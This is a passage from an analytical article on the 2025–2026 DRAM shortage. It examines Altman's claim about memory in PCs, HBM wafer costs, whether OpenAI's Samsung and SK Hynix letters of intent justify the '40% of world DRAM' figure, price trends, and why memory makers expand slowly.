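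The 43% is the inference cluster's average. The third row is the home PC's hours multiplied by an occupancy of 63%, assuming the PC is off the rest of the time. The 59% would be the average for a service that is completely full for 12 hours a day and falls to 17.6% of that at night, as the agent platform in the section on sharing does. Real services keep some capacity in reserve, so they would average less. Bandwidth is missing because none of the PC studies measured it.

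In the last row, the advantage can reach or exceed the 20-fold that Altman implied, but that row counts only AI work. Of the rows that cover all PC use, only the first reaches 20-fold. It does so for a PC used 72 minutes a day, and only if being switched on counts as being in use. The third row is a fairer comparison because it includes both the hours when a PC is off and the empty space in a data center. In that row, the advantage is still large for a lightly used PC, but only about threefold for one that somebody works on all week.

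For people who want to run AI at home, the 5% matters less than Altman made it seem, because the 39-fold saving from shared copies of a model in the busy-hour calculation doesn't depend on it. His broader complaint about memory in everybody's computers does depend on the 5%, because people's games and documents don't share a copy of anything.

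## Whether memory kept out of PCs would reach AI data centers

Sharing a model saves the world memory only if data centers can get the memory that PC owners do without, a condition Altman didn't mention. Data centers can use almost none of the memory already in people's PCs. But manufacturers can make server memory or HBM in the future instead of PC memory, though the same wafers yield fewer gigabytes of HBM.

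### Memory already in PCs

Reusing the LPDDR5 soldered into a thin laptop would require melting the solder without damaging the chips, then cleaning them, testing them and mounting them on new boards. Each laptop would yield perhaps only 16 GB.

Desktop memory modules can be removed by hand, but most servers cannot use them. A server's registered module runs on a 12-volt supply and a DDR5 desktop module on 5 volts, and their notches are in different places to prevent mix-ups. Server modules also have extra chips that store 8 or 16 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which let the server detect a bit that has flipped by accident and usually correct it. Most desktop modules lack these chips. Error correction matters more in data centers because a company with millions of chips has to expect flipped bits all the time, while a gamer might never notice one.

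Some small servers accept desktop-style modules, but desktop modules are also too small for AI work. A large server might have 32 memory slots. With a 16 GB module in each, it would hold 512 GB, half as much as the H100 server that Yang and Armour tested.

Some loose memory chips are traded, but not from gaming PCs to data centers. *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Purism, a small maker of phones and laptops, resorted to buying chips on eBay, presumably for consumer devices. In China, people desolder HBM from finished AI processors and reuse it, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). That memory was already made for AI, and they salvage it because US export rules ban sales of separate HBM stacks to China but allow sales of some processors that contain them.

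A gamer who keeps 32 GB in a PC isn't withholding memory that a data center could plug in. Selling a module to someone who would otherwise have bought a new one could still help indirectly, because memory makers would have one fewer to produce for PCs.

### From wafer to product

For future output, the makers' choice depends on how far a wafer has got:

1. **Before the wafer starts.** DDR5, LPDDR5 and HBM chips have different circuits, so the maker has to decide which of them to print. It cannot change its mind later.
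2. **In the factory.** Machines build up the circuits layer by layer over about three months. HBM wafers need further steps, in which machines etch holes through the silicon, fill them with metal and add tiny solder bumps on both sides.
3. **Packaging.** The maker tests the chips and cuts them apart. It packages DDR5 chips separately and HBM chips in stacks.
4. **Modules.** DDR5 chips go onto desktop modules or server modules. The same chip can often go into either, so this is the last point at which a maker can move memory from PCs to servers.

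If PC makers ordered less DDR5, some of the chips could be in servers within weeks. Switching to LPDDR5X for AI servers would take at least a few months, because memory makers would have to start new wafers. HBM would take longer, about four months to make the chips plus time to stack and test them.

Even that assumes the production line has the right equipment. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that the same lines make HBM and standard DRAM. But a line that has only made DDR5 lacks the tools for HBM's vertical connections. Patel and colleagues call those tools the main bottleneck in converting DDR capacity to HBM. Switching tens of thousands of wafers a month to HBM takes about a year. At the end of 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean report that Samsung planned to go from 170,000 HBM wafers a month to about 250,000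 by the end of 2026, partly by converting existing lines and partly by expanding a new one.

### Why HBM takes more wafer

The vertical connections in HBM take up space that could have held data. Patel and colleagues compare an SK Hynix DDR4 chip, which stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter, with an SK Hynix HBM3 chip, which stores 0.16. The HBM3 chip therefore needs 1.85 times as much silicon for each bit.

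Makers also throw away a larger share of high-bandwidth memory than of ordinary DRAM. If each of the 12 bonds in a 12-chip stack succeeds 99% of the time, only about 89% of the stacks will work (0.99¹²), and a single bad bond can ruin 12 good chips. Patel and colleagues think the larger losses come earlier, on the wafer, partly because the connections have to carry power all the way up the stack. Raising the ratio from 1.85 to 3 would take a loss of nearly 40% relative to ordinary DRAM. This is only a rough check, because the two densities are from older chips.

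Micron put the ratio at three to one in December 2025. By May 2026, its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said it was more than three to one and rising with each generation, according to Otto (2026), in *Micron*. On its June earnings call, Micron (2026) again said the ratio was increasing but gave no new number. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Taiwanese estimate of four to one.

In the earlier example with 1,000 independent users, the homes needed 21,000 GB and the data center 131 GB. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as PC memory, the data center's 131 GB takes as much as 393 GB of PC memory, which is still only about 1/53 of the homes' 21,000 GB. The table gives the saving in wafer area under other assumptions. The last column adds ordinary DRAM for the server's conventional processors, in the same proportion as in Yang and Armour's server.

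| Case | HBM needed | Saving at 3 to 1 | Saving at 4 to 1 | Saving at 3 to 1, with ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent users | 131 GB | 53× | 40× | 35× |
| Busy hour, 30% active | 540 GB | 13× | 10× | 8× |

The wafer ratio matters more when the data center runs a bigger model. With DeepSeek-V3, long agent conversations and 25 users per copy, the busy-hour example needed about 9,600 GB. In HBM, that takes as much wafer area as 29,000 GB of PC memory, more than the homes would have used for their small model. With 100 users per copy, the data center again uses less wafer area than the homes, but only by a factor of two. The comparison is not quite fair to the data center, which offers a far better model, but it shows that giving up home memory won't always free up memory overall.

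### Ordinary DRAM in AI servers

The wafer penalty for HBM doesn't apply to the ordinary DRAM in AI servers. Yang and Armour's H100 server has about 1.6 GB of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM. In Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X and serves two graphics processors with 288 GB of HBM each, which is about 2.7 GB of LPDDR5X for each gigabyte of HBM. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, the LPDDR5X in these racks takes almost as much wafer area as the HBM.

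Inference is one reason for the increase. Servers move the KV caches of some conversations from HBM to ordinary DRAM, and TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that this is driving production of high-capacity modules. According to TechInsights (2026), ordinary server memory was once a secondary consideration but is now a primary design constraint, because of longer conversations, AI agents and the thousands of sessions a service runs at once.

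Data centers compete most directly with laptops and phones for LPDDR5X. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026) reports that Micron expects low-power DRAM, on a removable module called SOCAM, to make up a growing share of data-center memory. It also says the wafer area needed per bit is rising for both low-power DRAM and HBM, so a gigabyte for a new server may take somewhat more wafer area than one for an old laptop.

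Profits give memory makers a reason to use spare wafers for ordinary server memory before HBM. In the quarter that ended in August 2026, Micron's operating margin was 88% in its mobile and PC unit, 85% in its core data-center unit and 76% in its cloud unit, which sells HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The incentive may not last, because Micron expects higher HBM prices to narrow the profit gap in 2027, according to 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026).

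Data centers would also have a use for more memory. Micron said in June that customers were limiting the growth in memory per server so they could build more servers. But data centers are also short of CPUs, and TrendForce said in its bulletin that it expected growth in server memory to depend heavily on that shortage easing. Some of the memory kept out of PCs might therefore sit unused until more CPUs were available, or go into phones and cars.

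### Who uses the world's DRAM

In March, the research firm Gartner forecast that servers would take 38% of DRAM by capacity and 45% by revenue in 2026 (Pant, 2026, *Forecast*). Some published figures are much higher, such as the one in the title of Tech4Gamers' *Data Centers Will Eat Up 70% Of Memory Chips Made This Year* (2026). DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that servers will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027.

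The table compares these with total DRAM output in 2026, estimated at about 40 exabytes (EB, billions of gigabytes). TrendForce relayed that estimate along with the four-to-one ratio. The phone and PC rows are rough calculations from round numbers.

| Use | DRAM in 2026 | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 15 EB | 38% | Gartner's forecast |
| Phones | 9 EB | 22% | 1.1 billion phones with 8 GB |
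| PCs | 4 EB | 10% | 250 million PCs with 16 GB |
| HBM | 3.75 EB | 9% | An early TrendForce forecast |

The HBM figure comes from I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. It may overlap with the server row. It could also be too high, because by the Taiwanese estimate, AI uses nearly 20% of DRAM capacity. If each gigabyte of HBM takes as much capacity as four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, that leaves room for only about 2 EB of HBM.

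If phones and PCs take about a third of all DRAM, data centers can't be taking 70% of it, since cars, televisions and game consoles use some too. The 70% is probably a share of spending or of some narrower group of chips. The 60% for 2027 is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's figure, because reaching it would require almost twice as much memory for servers as in 2026. Micron expects data-center shipments to have more than doubled, but over two years.

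### What smaller PCs would free

If makers ship 250 million PCs a year and cut the average memory per PC from 16 GB to 12 GB, they free 250 million × 4 GB, or 1 EB, a year. The table shows how much that would add to either server memory or HBM, using the supplies above and a ratio of three to one.

| Average cut per PC | Memory freed | Share of all DRAM | Added server memory | *or* added HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
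| 2 GB | 0.5 EB | 1.25% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 GB | 1 EB | 2.5% | 7% | 9% |
| 8 GB | 2 EB | 5% | 13% | 18% |

A 4 GB cut in every new PC would free about one exabyte of memory. Split between HBM and LPDDR5X as in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, that would supply about 600,000 AI processors, slightly more than SpaceX has in Colossus 2. It would also cover about two-fifths of the 6.3% shortfall that Pant forecast for 2026. But it equals only seven or eight weeks of the industry's ordinary growth, since Micron expected DRAM shipments to rise by 20-odd percent, or about 7 EB, in 2026.

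The buyers Altman was answering account for far less memory. If a million people each ordered an extra 64 GB to run AI at home, they would take 0.064 EB, or 0.16% of the world's DRAM, so data centers would gain little if these buyers went without it. Altman didn't mention phones, but cutting 4 GB from every new one would free more memory than all new PCs contain.

### Cuts in 2026

PC makers have been cutting memory. TrendForce had forecast that mid-range laptops would shift toward 8 GB and that high-end ones would mostly have 16 GB, according to Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage*. *8GB of RAM is back on laptops* (Freedman, 2026) reports that by June, Dell, Acer, Microsoft and Chuwi had all gone back to 8 GB on some laptops. In late November, Asus's co-chief executive said that basic PCs would offer only 8 GB from now on, according to *Bad news, budget fans*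 (Amir, 2026). IDC (2026), another research firm, expected similar cuts in phones, with a model that once had 12 GB now coming with 8 GB.

Cutting a basic laptop's memory from 16 GB to 8 GB saves 8 GB, so half of all new PCs would need that cut to lower the average by 4 GB. These reports cover particular models and don't show that the average has fallen that much. Cheaper machines can also sell in larger numbers, and each additional laptop needs memory. IDC (2026) raised its notebook forecast in June because Apple's low-cost MacBook Neo was selling better than expected.

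Data centers are getting some of the memory that would otherwise have gone into PCs and phones. Pant forecast that memory makers would move wafers to AI server memory on a massive scale, and that the shortage would reduce the memory going into phones and PCs by 7% in 2026, which is about 1 EB on the rough figures above. Micron's results fit that forecast. Its mobile and PC unit was the only one to ship less memory in the summer quarter, even though it had the highest margin.

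## OpenAI's memory purchases and the price rise

In its first story on the remark, TechRadar called Altman the head of "one of the companies responsible" for the memory shortage. If that is right, he was scolding PC owners over a problem he had helped cause. The claim is based mostly on a figure from October 2025, when OpenAI and two memory makers spoke of 900,000 wafers a month. Reporters calculated that this was about 40% of the world's DRAM.

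### The letters of intent

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix were joining its Stargate data-center project. The two companies planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is a blank wafer entering the factory. The announcement gave no price or delivery dates and did not commit OpenAI to buying anything.

The Korean companies were no more specific. *OpenAI and Samsung Sign Agreement to Build Global AI Infrastructure* (Hamberger, 2025) describes a letter of intent between OpenAI and four Samsung companies, under which Samsung Electronics would be a "strategic memory partner". For SK Hynix, *OpenAI Partners With Korea’s Samsung, SK Hynix on Stargate, Memory Chips, More* (Crouse, 2025) reports "projected demand" of up to 900,000 wafer starts.

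A letter of intent records what the signers hope to agree on later, and either side can usually withdraw without paying. A purchase contract fixes a quantity, a price and delivery dates, and a buyer who backs out usually has to pay. Letters of intent can still affect the market, because manufacturers may plan around them and other buyers may rush to order first.

The wording grew firmer as the figure spread:

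| Source | Description of the 900,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An output that Samsung and SK Hynix are "targeting" |
| Crouse, on SK Hynix | Projected demand, as an upper limit |
| The Korea Daily | OpenAI's forecast of what Stargate will need |
| Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser | What OpenAI was "seeking to order" |
| Contrary Research | What OpenAI "planned to consume" |

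The third row comes from The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate project*, and the last two come from Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional*. A year later, the Korea Herald explainer *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) called the figure a production target and "not a binding order".

### From 900,000 wafers to 40%

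The percentage comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM*, which compared the 900,000 wafers with TechInsights' estimate that the world's DRAM factories could start 2.07 million wafers a month, giving 43%. The article said only that Stargate "could" take this much. The figure then gained authority as it was repeated. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* is not independent confirmation from the research firm, because it comes from TrendForce's separate news team and credits Tom's Hardware.

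The arithmetic is correct, but it divides a future need by present capacity, and OpenAI's announcement was about increasing production. If all 900,000 wafers came from new factory lines, factories worldwide would start 2.97 million a month, OpenAI's share would be 30%, and no other buyer would lose supply. If they all came from existing lines, they would take about two-thirds of what Samsung and SK Hynix were making, assuming the two firms' share of wafers matched their share of revenue.

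It is also unclear when OpenAI expected to need this much memory. DIGITIMES described a long-term supply for a project that would spend up to $500 billion by 2029. *OpenAI signs LOIs with Samsung, SK on memory supply*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, puts the need "toward 2029", but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that date.

The deals' estimated value suggests a much smaller quantity. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog put it at over 100 trillion won, or $71 billion, across four years. The world was then spending about $41 billion a quarter on DRAM, so 43% of one year's supply would have cost around $71 billion. Spread over four years, the same money would buy about 11% of the world's DRAM at those prices. It would buy even fewer wafers if much of the memory were HBM, as the Korean newspaper MK expected, because a wafer of HBM was then worth more than a wafer of PC memory.

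### What has happened since

Shaik (2026), in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI and Samsung further expanded their partnership in September to include custom AI chips and next-generation memory. But neither OpenAI nor the Korean makers have announced how much memory OpenAI has ordered or received.

Altman flew to South Korea the day after the Cheeky Pint episode came out. He met about 50 Samsung executives that Saturday and then had lunch with SK's chairman. Samsung described the meeting as a seminar about AI in business, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more* notes that neither side announced a new memory deal. Altman's hardware chief and the head of Samsung's chip division were also there, so the two companies may well have discussed memory too.

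Samsung and SK Hynix had little left to sell Altman. Samsung had just told investors that its HBM for 2027 was sold out, Jie reports, and SK Hynix had firm contracts or customers in negotiation for everything it would make through 2029. In July 2026, the two makers had reached supply agreements worth $950 billion with Nvidia, Broadcom and other US companies, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips under $950b US* (2026). That is 13 times the estimate for OpenAI's deals, although the agreements may cover different periods.

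However, OpenAI will end up using some of that memory. Nvidia's processors come with HBM already attached, and Broadcom is helping OpenAI develop its own AI chip. OpenAI also rents computing from cloud companies, which buy the servers' memory themselves. So the missing purchase orders don't show that OpenAI uses little memory, and nobody outside these companies can calculate its share by adding up its orders.

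### The stockpiling rumor

A more serious accusation is that OpenAI has been hoarding memory to keep it from rivals. The rumor probably arose partly because the industry measures output in wafers, so "900,000 wafers" can be mistaken for a shipment of silicon discs.

Contrary Research describes both deals as purchases of "uncut, unfinished raw wafers", which OpenAI could later have turned into ordinary DRAM or HBM. But when the deals were announced, Tom's Hardware wrote that it was not yet clear who would cut the wafers and build the chips. OpenAI's announcement mentions only memory chips. Even if OpenAI did buy wafers, that would not show that it wanted to keep them from anyone.

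Hoarding on the rumored scale is very implausible because of its cost. At third-quarter 2026 prices, 43% of the world's DRAM would cost about $330 billion a year. OpenAI's entire infrastructure budget, $750 billion through 2030, would cover a little over two years of that and leave nothing for processors, buildings or electricity. The $950 billion in agreements also shows that other AI companies can still get memory.

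OpenAI has been short of computing capacity. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it couldn't keep up with demand. This is weaker evidence that it isn't withholding memory, since a company could have plenty of memory but too few processors, or could be storing uncut wafers, which can't be used to run ChatGPT. OpenAI may well keep some spare memory, as many companies do in a shortage, but there is no good evidence that it is withholding memory from others.

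### Prices since mid-2025

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually every quarter. The table shows TrendForce's contract prices for conventional DRAM alongside the industry's revenue, which also includes HBM. The first-quarter revenue is calculated from the growth rates of later quarters.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change in revenue | Change in contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
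| Q3 2025 | $41 billion | +31% | – |
| Q4 2025 | $54 billion | +29% | +45–50% (forecast) |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | +80% | Nearly doubled (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | $154 billion | +60% | About +80% |
| Q3 2026 | $192 billion | +25% | +13–18% |
| Q4 2026 | – | – | +10–15% (forecast) |

The latest revenue figure is from Evertiq, and the last two price changes are from its *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Revenue can rise more slowly than contract prices because some customers have long-term agreements that limit price increases.

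The 80% figure for the second quarter comes from press reports that TrendForce relayed, in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Those reports also put the third-quarter rise at 40%, far above TrendForce's own figure of 13–18%. If prices had risen by 40% while revenue rose by 25%, shipments would have fallen by about 11%. With a price rise of 13–18%, shipments would have grown by about 8%, which is more plausible because makers were selling all they could produce.

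Almost all the revenue growth came from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites Counterpoint figures that put third-quarter revenue 369% higher than a year earlier and shipments only about 4% higher. The average price of a gigabyte of DRAM therefore rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). This average includes HBM, whose price rose less than that of ordinary DRAM.

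Spot prices, which traders pay for chips available immediately, respond faster than contract prices to changes in market sentiment. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update*, one of TrendForce's weekly updates, reports that buyers were reluctant to pay more and that prices for common DDR4 chips, the generation before DDR5, rose only 0.28%. Spot prices can stall like this well before contract prices level off.

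Retail prices, which gamers pay, are harder to establish. 新智元's figures for a 32 GB DDR5 kit are a little over $70 in late 2025 and nearly $450 at the end of October 2026. A month later, *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gave a US average of about $675 and still rising. The $450 is more likely to be the price of a cheap kit and the $675 an average that includes faster and higher-end ones, because prices probably did not rise by half in November, when contract prices were rising by 10–15% a quarter. Neither source tracks a single kit over time, so the sixfold rise in 新智元's figures is only a rough guide to what any particular buyer faced.

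### Effects on consumer products

In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand of memory and SSDs, and stop shipping Crucial products to shops at the end of February 2026. It said AI data centers had caused a surge in demand and that it wanted to supply its larger customers better. Micron still sells memory to PC makers. The closure is hard to blame on OpenAI's letters of intent, since Micron was not a party to them.

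PC makers have raised prices and cut specifications, including SSD sizes in mainstream models. Research firms estimated that PC shipments fell by 21% to 22.4%, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026).

Phone production has been shrinking too. Drawing on TrendForce's research, 蘇 (2026) explains in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that memory makers have moved capacity to servers and phone makers have used up their stock of cheap chips. Counterpoint linked rising phone prices to component costs and thought buyers in emerging markets were the most exposed, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

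The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X each have 16 GB of GDDR6, a fast DRAM for graphics. 蘇 reports that memory makers are cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market, while some PC brands are considering GDDR6 again to save money. Console makers may therefore face more competition for a shrinking supply.

### The fall in Intel's shares

Intel lost almost 29% of its market value on October 30, 2026, its worst day since 1974. Intel's financial results caused the drop, not the Cheeky Pint episode released the day before. The company forecast revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion for the last quarter of the year, while analysts had expected about $17 billion.

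Intel blamed a weak PC market. Memory prices had made PCs more expensive, and companies had less money for new laptops. Intel expected PC shipments to fall by 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). An Intel vice president said the damage from memory prices had come "a little sooner and deeper than we thought".

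Memory was not the only cause. MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) reports several others:

- An explosion at an Intel factory in Israel took $300 million off the forecast. That is about a fifth of the gap between the middle of Intel's range and the $17.1 billion that analysts expected.
- Analysts at Jefferies and Morgan Stanley expected Intel to keep losing market share to its competitors.
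- A fund manager pointed out that component shortages kept Intel from taking full advantage of strong demand for server chips.
- Another analyst worried that Intel was investing heavily in making chips for other companies without enough firm customers.

Intel is a good example of how expensive memory affects other businesses, but its case provides very little evidence about OpenAI's part in the shortage. The AI boom also helped Intel, whose data-center revenue grew by nearly 80% in a year.

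### How much of the demand is OpenAI's?

OpenAI cannot have been taking 40% of the world's DRAM in 2026. Gartner forecast that all the world's servers would take 38%. Even if HBM adds another 9% to that, a 40% share for OpenAI would leave only 7% of the world's DRAM for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and every other server owner.

OpenAI's spending plan allows a rough estimate of its share of world DRAM spending. The plan's $750 billion, spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, is $150 billion a year. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026) puts DRAM and flash (the memory in SSDs) at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. The same proportion of OpenAI's plan would be about $70 billion a year. If OpenAI spent all of that on DRAM, its share would be 11% of world DRAM revenue, which is on course to reach about $650 billion in 2026. That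 is likely too high for 2026, because some of the money would go on flash and a growing company probably spends less in the first year than in the last.

The $71 billion estimate for the Korean deals also came to 11% of the world's DRAM at late-2025 prices. If that was a fixed sum, it would buy only about 2% at third-quarter 2026 prices. OpenAI's share in 2026 was therefore probably between 2% and 10%. Both methods rely on other people's estimates and assume an even spread over the years, so the true figure could be outside this range, but it is very unlikely to be near 40%.

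A small share can still have a large effect on prices, because memory makers can't quickly produce more and buyers are slow to use less. Let s be OpenAI's share of DRAM and e the elasticity of everyone else's demand, meaning roughly the percentage by which they buy less when the price rises by 1%. If supply is fixed:

price without OpenAI = actual price × (1 − s)^(1/e)

The actual price rose 4.5-fold in a year. The table shows how much it would have risen without OpenAI, for two assumed values of e.

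| OpenAI's share | Price rise if e = 0.2 | Price rise if e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 10% | 2.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 43% | None (prices fall) | None (prices fall) |

If OpenAI takes 10% of DRAM, prices would have roughly tripled even without its purchases. A kit that cost $70 would now cost about $200 instead of $315, so OpenAI would still be responsible for a large part of the increase. If OpenAI had really taken 40%, as in the bottom row, it could have caused the entire price rise by itself, which is why that figure matters so much to the accusation.

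The calculation probably overstates OpenAI's effect. Without ChatGPT, many of its users would have gone to Google or Anthropic, which would have needed more memory to serve them.

### The other causes

The other cloud and AI companies are the biggest cause of the price rise. TrendForce expected the large cloud companies' capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026. Some of the extra spending results from the shortage rather than causing it, because the same memory costs more. But the companies would hardly have paid such prices unless they strongly needed the chips.

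The shift to HBM made this demand harder to meet. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as PC memory, making 2 exabytes of it uses wafers that could have been made into 6 exabytes of PC memory. The net loss is 4 exabytes, about a tenth of the world's DRAM output. For comparison, a shortfall of 6% was enough for Gartner to forecast a severe shortage. By June 2026, the shortage had spread from HBM and other premium products to virtually all kinds of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026).

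The memory makers also contributed to the price rise. After a glut in 2023, they cut production and investment, which left them less prepared for the boom. They have since reduced output of older types of DRAM used in televisions and home routers. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that makers were still restricting shipments in October, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This forecast probably describes what was left for smaller buyers after the big customers had taken their share. It can't refer to total output, because factories were running and shipments were growing.

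The makers have profited enormously. Altman predicted on Cheeky Pint that each of them would make about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year. High profits don't prove that the makers planned the shortage, and a simpler explanation for their choices is that server customers offered them more money.

Buyers' fear of running out has made the shortage worse. PC makers were still buying memory aggressively in late 2026, despite weak PC sales, because they expected even less to be available in 2027. SK Hynix's head of HBM sales said customers were requesting over twice what the company could supply. Some of those requests may be inflated, since a customer who expects to receive half an order has a reason to ask for double.

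OpenAI may have contributed to the price rise mostly through that fear. Every other buyer learned from its announcement that a rich newcomer hoped to take an enormous quantity of memory. Buyers who panicked over the 900,000 wafers would have pushed prices up even if OpenAI never bought any. Contract prices rose sharply in the same quarter, but the timing is only weak evidence, because DRAM revenue had already jumped by 31% in the quarter before the announcement and the cloud companies were increasing their own orders at the same time.

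### How articles on the remark made the link

TechRadar's description of OpenAI as "one of the companies responsible" is fair, because AI companies' demand is the main cause of the shortage and OpenAI is a large AI company, though it shares that responsibility with others. 新智元's description of Altman as one of the world's largest buyers of memory is also plausible, but it is hard to verify because OpenAI's purchases are mostly secret or go through other companies.

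Tom's Hardware linked OpenAI to the shortage by opening with a joke that contrasted Altman's full data centers with the reader's 32 GB. The joke gave the impression that OpenAI had memory to spare, although the company was turning away paying customers. It did not claim that OpenAI had caused the shortage.

A few days later, Tom's Hardware went further than the evidence by presenting the purpose of Altman's Seoul trip as a fact in its headline, *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*. TechRadar also used "try and secure more RAM" in its headline, but in the article it called this a reasonable reading, not a certainty.

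The claims that are clearly too strong are about the 2025 deals. The 40% figure was an upper limit on OpenAI's future need for memory, so it is wrong to write that OpenAI *bought* 40% of the world's memory. Contrary Research came close to this error by reporting that OpenAI alone planned to consume up to 40% and that the deals were to buy wafers. TechSpot blamed expensive PCs on AI data centers in general, without singling out OpenAI, and that is about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

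## Why memory makers are slow to expand

Altman's solution to the shortage is more production, and on Cheeky Pint he explained why he thought memory makers were slow to expand. They used to invest about $20 billion to earn $19 billion, he said. Each now stands to make around $100 billion a year in free cash flow, the cash left after costs, taxes and investments. He said they still build cautiously because overbuilding nearly ruined them in the past.

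According to a secondhand account, he also said that the invisible hand was failing, meaning that high prices were not increasing supply as they should. This may be a paraphrase, since White's long quotation from the interview begins after this part of the conversation and doesn't include the phrase. The claim is only partly right. High prices have prompted Samsung to invest far more, but the extra chips will take years to arrive.

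### Profits and investment

The $100 billion figure is too low for Samsung. Its operating profit for July to September was 107.4 trillion won, or about $80.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reports from Samsung's quarterly filing that the company earned 254.2 trillion won and invested 56.9 trillion in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting that investment and a quarter of the profit for tax leaves about 134 trillion won, or $100 billion, for the nine months.

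Kyal (2026), writing for S&P Global, puts Samsung's second-quarter free cash flow at 91 trillion won. That is slightly more than the quarter's operating profit, so it presumably includes money that Samsung will soon owe in tax or that customers paid early.

The table gives a rough estimate for all three makers, assuming a full year at the pace of their latest quarter. Samsung's margin comes from *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026). SK Hynix's margin is an assumption. Micron's is its cloud unit's margin, which was lower than those of its PC and core data-center units.

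| Maker | Revenue in the quarter | Operating margin | Profit for a year, less 25% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chips only | $110 billion | 72% | $239 billion |
| SK Hynix, DRAM only | $55 billion | 72% (assumed) | $119 billion |
| Micron | $55 billion | 76% | $125 billion |

On these numbers, SK Hynix could invest $19 billion a year and Micron $25 billion, and each would still have $100 billion left. Altman's figure is therefore about right for both companies if prices hold for a full year.

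His older figures fit bad years better than good ones. In 2018, at the peak of an earlier boom, Samsung's chip division earned about 45 trillion won and invested about 24 trillion. The slump of 2022 and 2023 was much worse than he described. People had bought many PCs and phones during the pandemic, and when they stopped, device makers used the memory they had in stock instead of buying more. Prices collapsed, and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023.

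Samsung kept investing through the slump, while SK Hynix and Micron cut their spending by 40% or more. In the third quarter of 2023, Samsung as a whole made an operating profit of 2.43 trillion won, according to Hwang in *Samsung flags Q3 earnings shock; chip head apologizes for weak results*. It invested 11.4 trillion won that quarter, according to a company statement that TechPowerUp reproduced.

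| Samsung | 2023 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, third quarter | 2.43 trillion won | 107.4 trillion won | 44× |
| Planned investment, full year | 53.7 trillion won | 84.4 trillion won | 1.6× |
| Chip investment within that plan | 47.5 trillion won | 76.8 trillion won | 1.6× |

The contrast is so extreme partly because 2023 was the bottom of the slump. Higher chip prices also don't make a factory more expensive to build, so there is no reason for investment to rise as fast as profit. But Samsung can clearly afford to build more, since it invested only 22% of its operating profit in the first nine months of 2026.

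Samsung had other businesses to fall back on, so "nearly ruined" overstates its trouble, but some former rivals did fail. Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, both after gluts. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron survived, and their managers are now deciding how much to build.

Memory makers are building more than Altman suggests. Samsung is raising its investment by over 60% in 2026, according to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site. The spending started slowly, and Kyal notes that the 14.1 trillion won Samsung spent in the second quarter was 31.5% below what analysts expected. To meet its plan, Samsung has to spend about 27.5 trillion won in the last quarter. Some of that will go to factories that make processors for other companies, such as its new one in Texas, and won't increase memory production.

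### From money to chips

A new memory factory has to go through several stages, and money can shorten only some of them:

1. **Site.** The company needs land, permits, water and a very large power supply.
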